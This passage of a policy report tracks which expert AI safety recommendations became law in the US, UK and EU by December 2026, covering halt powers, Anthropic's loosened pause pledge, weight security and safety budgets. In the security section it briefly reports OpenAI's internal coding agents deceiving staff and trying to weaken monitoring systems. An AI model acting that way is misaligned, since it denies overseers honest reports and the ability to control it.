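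Anthropic's draft provoked a sharper argument. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said it could make dangerous models harder to block than under current law, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Baker Botts confirms that every federal agency except the Commerce Department would lose the ability to suspend a model. Officials would also have to persuade a judge that widespread deaths or $1 billion in damage were imminent, which would be far worse than any incident companies had disclosed by then.

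Involving a judge could protect a company from officials who dislike it, which matters after the Commerce Department's improvised order against Anthropic in June 2026. But the judge could review an order after the department had stopped the model, as happens with many other emergency orders. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied to the critics that the company would reconsider the risk thresholds and change the part that overrides state laws.

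President Trump said in September that existing powers were enough, which suggests he would not sign any of these bills. Florida is trying another route by seeking to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Outside the United States, 20 governments and the EU adopted *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* in September, according to Buza and Yönt Gökcen (2026) in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, but it does not give any regulator the power to stop a company.

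Companies can also stop development on their own. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models on 25 September and then cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. However, four people who pay for AI chatbots have filed a proposed class action against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, arguing that the companies broke antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. Whatever the merits of the case, a legal power to halt development has a practical advantage, because companies that obey a government order are much harder to accuse of conspiring.

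### If-then commitments and Anthropic's pledge

If-then commitments spread in 2025. By November at least 12 companies had published or announced a framework for managing the risks of their most advanced models, more than double the number at the start of the year, according to the update by Bengio and colleagues. The 12 include Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia but not China's Zhipu.ai, which had promised a framework in Seoul.

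The commitments also affected what companies did. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with stronger safeguards because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. The scientists had wanted developers to respond to uncertain test results this way, without waiting for proof of danger. However, the companies reported these measures themselves, and outsiders had few ways to check how well the safeguards worked.

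The frameworks are far vaguer about how much risk is acceptable. Many do not explain how a capability would lead to harm, so readers have to infer the acceptable level of risk from the company's chosen response. A company can then decide that a new model falls just short of the threshold without contradicting anything it has published.

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened the most demanding part of its own framework, a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The promise now depends on how far behind Anthropic's rivals are, as well as on the danger of its model and the quality of its safeguards, so it may never apply in a close race.

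This is hard to reconcile with the commitments that Anthropic signed in Seoul, which made no exception for competition.

One defense of the change is that if one careful company stops while the others continue, the most advanced models will soon come from less careful companies, and the pause may have protected nobody. Amodei's call in September for the whole industry to slow down is consistent with that reasoning. But every leading developer could make the same argument, and then none would stop. Anthropic's decision shows why the scientists wanted if-then commitments only as a stopgap. No government took part in the decision, so it is a company retreat rather than a government rollback.

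California can now fine a large AI developer that breaks its own safety framework, but this may encourage companies to commit to less in their frameworks.

### Security against hostile states

No law in force sets a standard for protecting model weights from a large country's intelligence service. The EU's code of practice covers only insiders and non-state attackers, and the American government no longer receives reports on how companies protect their weights.

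Voluntary promises have not filled the gap left by the rollback. One study in the November 2025 update found that, of their earlier commitments, AI companies had done best at marking AI-generated content and worst at securing model weights. This is unsurprising, because strong security is expensive, slows researchers down and goes unnoticed until it fails, while a watermark is cheap and visible to customers.

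On 20 October 2026, OpenAI reported that its own AI agents, while doing internal coding work, had tried to deceive staff and taken steps to weaken the company's monitoring systems. Such agents are another kind of insider, because they already have access to the company network that an outside attacker would have to break into.

Security cannot keep dangerous abilities secret for long. The update found that the best models with freely downloadable weights were less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a government that fails to steal a closed model may only have to wait for an open one to match it. But a delay of several months can still be valuable. Anyone who stole Mythos's weights would have taken away the head start Anthropic gave defenders.

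### One-third of research budgets

No government has adopted the one-third target, and no public evidence shows that any leading developer has reached it. Companies do not report safety spending in a form outsiders can compare, so the available estimates are indirect.

In their Science paper, Bengio and colleagues cited an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. If budgets were divided the same way, the share for safety would have to grow 11 to 33 times to reach one-third. But publications are a poor guide to spending, because companies keep some of their safety work private and a single experiment on a large model can cost more than many academic papers. The estimate also dates from 2024 or earlier.

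Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 would cover developers of very large models if they spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research or earn more than $500 million from AI. If a third of research spending went to safety, a company with a $1 billion research budget would spend about $333 million on it. That is almost four times the combined annual budgets of the British and American testing institutes, roughly $90 million.

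The one-third target would be difficult to enforce even if a government adopted it, because much safety work also has commercial value. For example, training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. A company could reach one-third by relabelling existing work, so enforcement would require an agreed definition of safety research and someone to check the accounts.

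### The completed table

"Binding" in the last column means that companies have to comply now. "Lost" means that a duty in force in January 2025 has ended.

| Recommendation | Adopted by 19 January 2025? | What happened in 2025 | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert institutions with authority and ample funds | In part: US and UK institutes without legal powers | Both governments changed the names and kept the testing | Voluntary for companies in the US and UK |
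| Whistleblower protection | Enacted in the EU, not yet in force | California passed SB 53; senators introduced a federal bill | Binding in the EU and California |
| Incident reporting | Enacted in the EU, not yet in force | The EU duty took effect; California passed SB 53 | Binding in the EU and California |
| Registration of frontier models | Binding in the US; enacted in the EU | Trump ended the US reports; the EU duty took effect | Lost in the US; binding in the EU |
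| Monitoring of supercomputers | Binding in the US | Trump ended it | Lost |
| Deep access for outside auditors | Voluntary, and much shallower | The EU's code added outside testing for its signatories | Voluntary, and still shallower |
| Mandatory risk assessment | Enacted in the EU, not yet in force | The EU duty took effect | Binding in the EU |
| Requirements that tighten at capability milestones | Binding in the US, but tied to computing power | Trump ended the US thresholds; stricter EU duties took effect above a computing threshold | Lost in US federal law; binding in the EU, still tied mainly to computing power |
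| Safety cases, with the burden of proof on developers | No | Several developers referred to safety cases in their frameworks | Never adopted as a duty; voluntary at some companies |
| Liability rule for frontier developers | No | The EU withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability | Never adopted |
| Readiness to license or halt development | No | No change | Never adopted |
| Security against state-level hackers | In part: reports binding in the US; a general duty enacted in the EU | Trump ended the reports; the EU duty took effect | Reports lost in the US; a lower standard binding in the EU |
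| If-then commitments | Voluntary | The number of companies with frameworks more than doubled | Voluntary; Anthropic weakened its pledge in 2026 |
| One-third of AI research budgets for safety | No | No change | Never adopted |

### Two tallies

A recommendation survives as an activity if a company or public body in one of the three jurisdictions still carries it out, at least in the diluted form it had in January 2025. It survives as a legal duty if a law in force requires it and companies cannot refuse.

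**As an activity, nine of the ten adopted recommendations survive.** The exception is the monitoring of supercomputers, which no government appears to have replaced.

Six of the ten recommendations survive as legal duties: whistleblower protection, incident reporting, registration, risk assessment, requirements that tighten at set thresholds, and security. Testing by the institutes, access for outside auditors, and if-then commitments continue, but they depend largely on companies' consent.

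The number of recommendations with legal force has risen since January 2025, as the next table shows.

| Source of law | Recommendations in force as duties, 19 January 2025 | The same, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law | 4 | 0 |
| UK law | 0 | 0 |
| EU law | 0 | 6 |
| Any of the three | 4 | 6 |

EU legislators had adopted all six duties, and set their starting dates, before January 2025, so the increase from four to six is not evidence of progress since then. If nobody had changed anything after that date, the EU would have its six duties and the United States would still have its four. The gains since then are the state laws, above all California's, which covers whistleblowers and incident reports.

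The EU's requirements also do not replace what American officials lost. OpenAI and Anthropic have to send incident reports to EU officials but not to US federal officials, who could act much faster against a company in San Francisco.

Several of these verdicts could reasonably have gone the other way.

| Recommendation | Verdict on legal duty | The case for the opposite verdict | Change to the count of six |
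|---|---|---|---|
| Expert institutions | Does not survive as one | The EU's AI Office can compel companies, though it is short of staff | +1 |
| If-then commitments | Do not survive as one | California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework | +1 |
| Registration | Survives | Notifying the Commission is much less than a record of the model throughout its life | −1 |
| Tightening requirements | Survives | The scientists wanted triggers based on capabilities, not computing power | −1 |
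| Security | Survives | The EU's standard leaves out the state attackers that the scientists were worried about | −1 |

The number of legal duties could therefore range from three on a strict reading to eight on a generous one. The count of activities varies less, though requiring white-box access would exclude outside auditing and reduce the count to eight. Licensing and halting could also count as adopted, since in January 2025 the AI Act already gave the Commission the power to recall a model. However these are counted, US federal law went from four duties to none.

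### What was rolled back and what was never won

Three of the four federal duties that Trump ended have a counterpart in the EU. The exception is the monitoring of computing clusters.

Safety cases, licensing, the one-third share and a liability rule for frontier developers were not lost in 2025, because governments had never adopted them. The same is true of the most demanding parts of some recommendations that governments did adopt, such as auditors' access to the inside of models and protection against state-level hackers.

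Governments are still working on some of the recommendations. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on legal reform, proposed in October 2026 that product liability should cover software and AI systems, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The commission is taking comments until 14 January 2027. In the United States, a business group called the Leadership Now Project asked the new Congress in November for mandatory incident reporting, liability rules and government power to halt deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks, as Lau and colleagues report. Congress has seldom acted on such requests. In June 2026, a selective list of federal AI bills by Steptoe (2026) contained only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images shared without consent.
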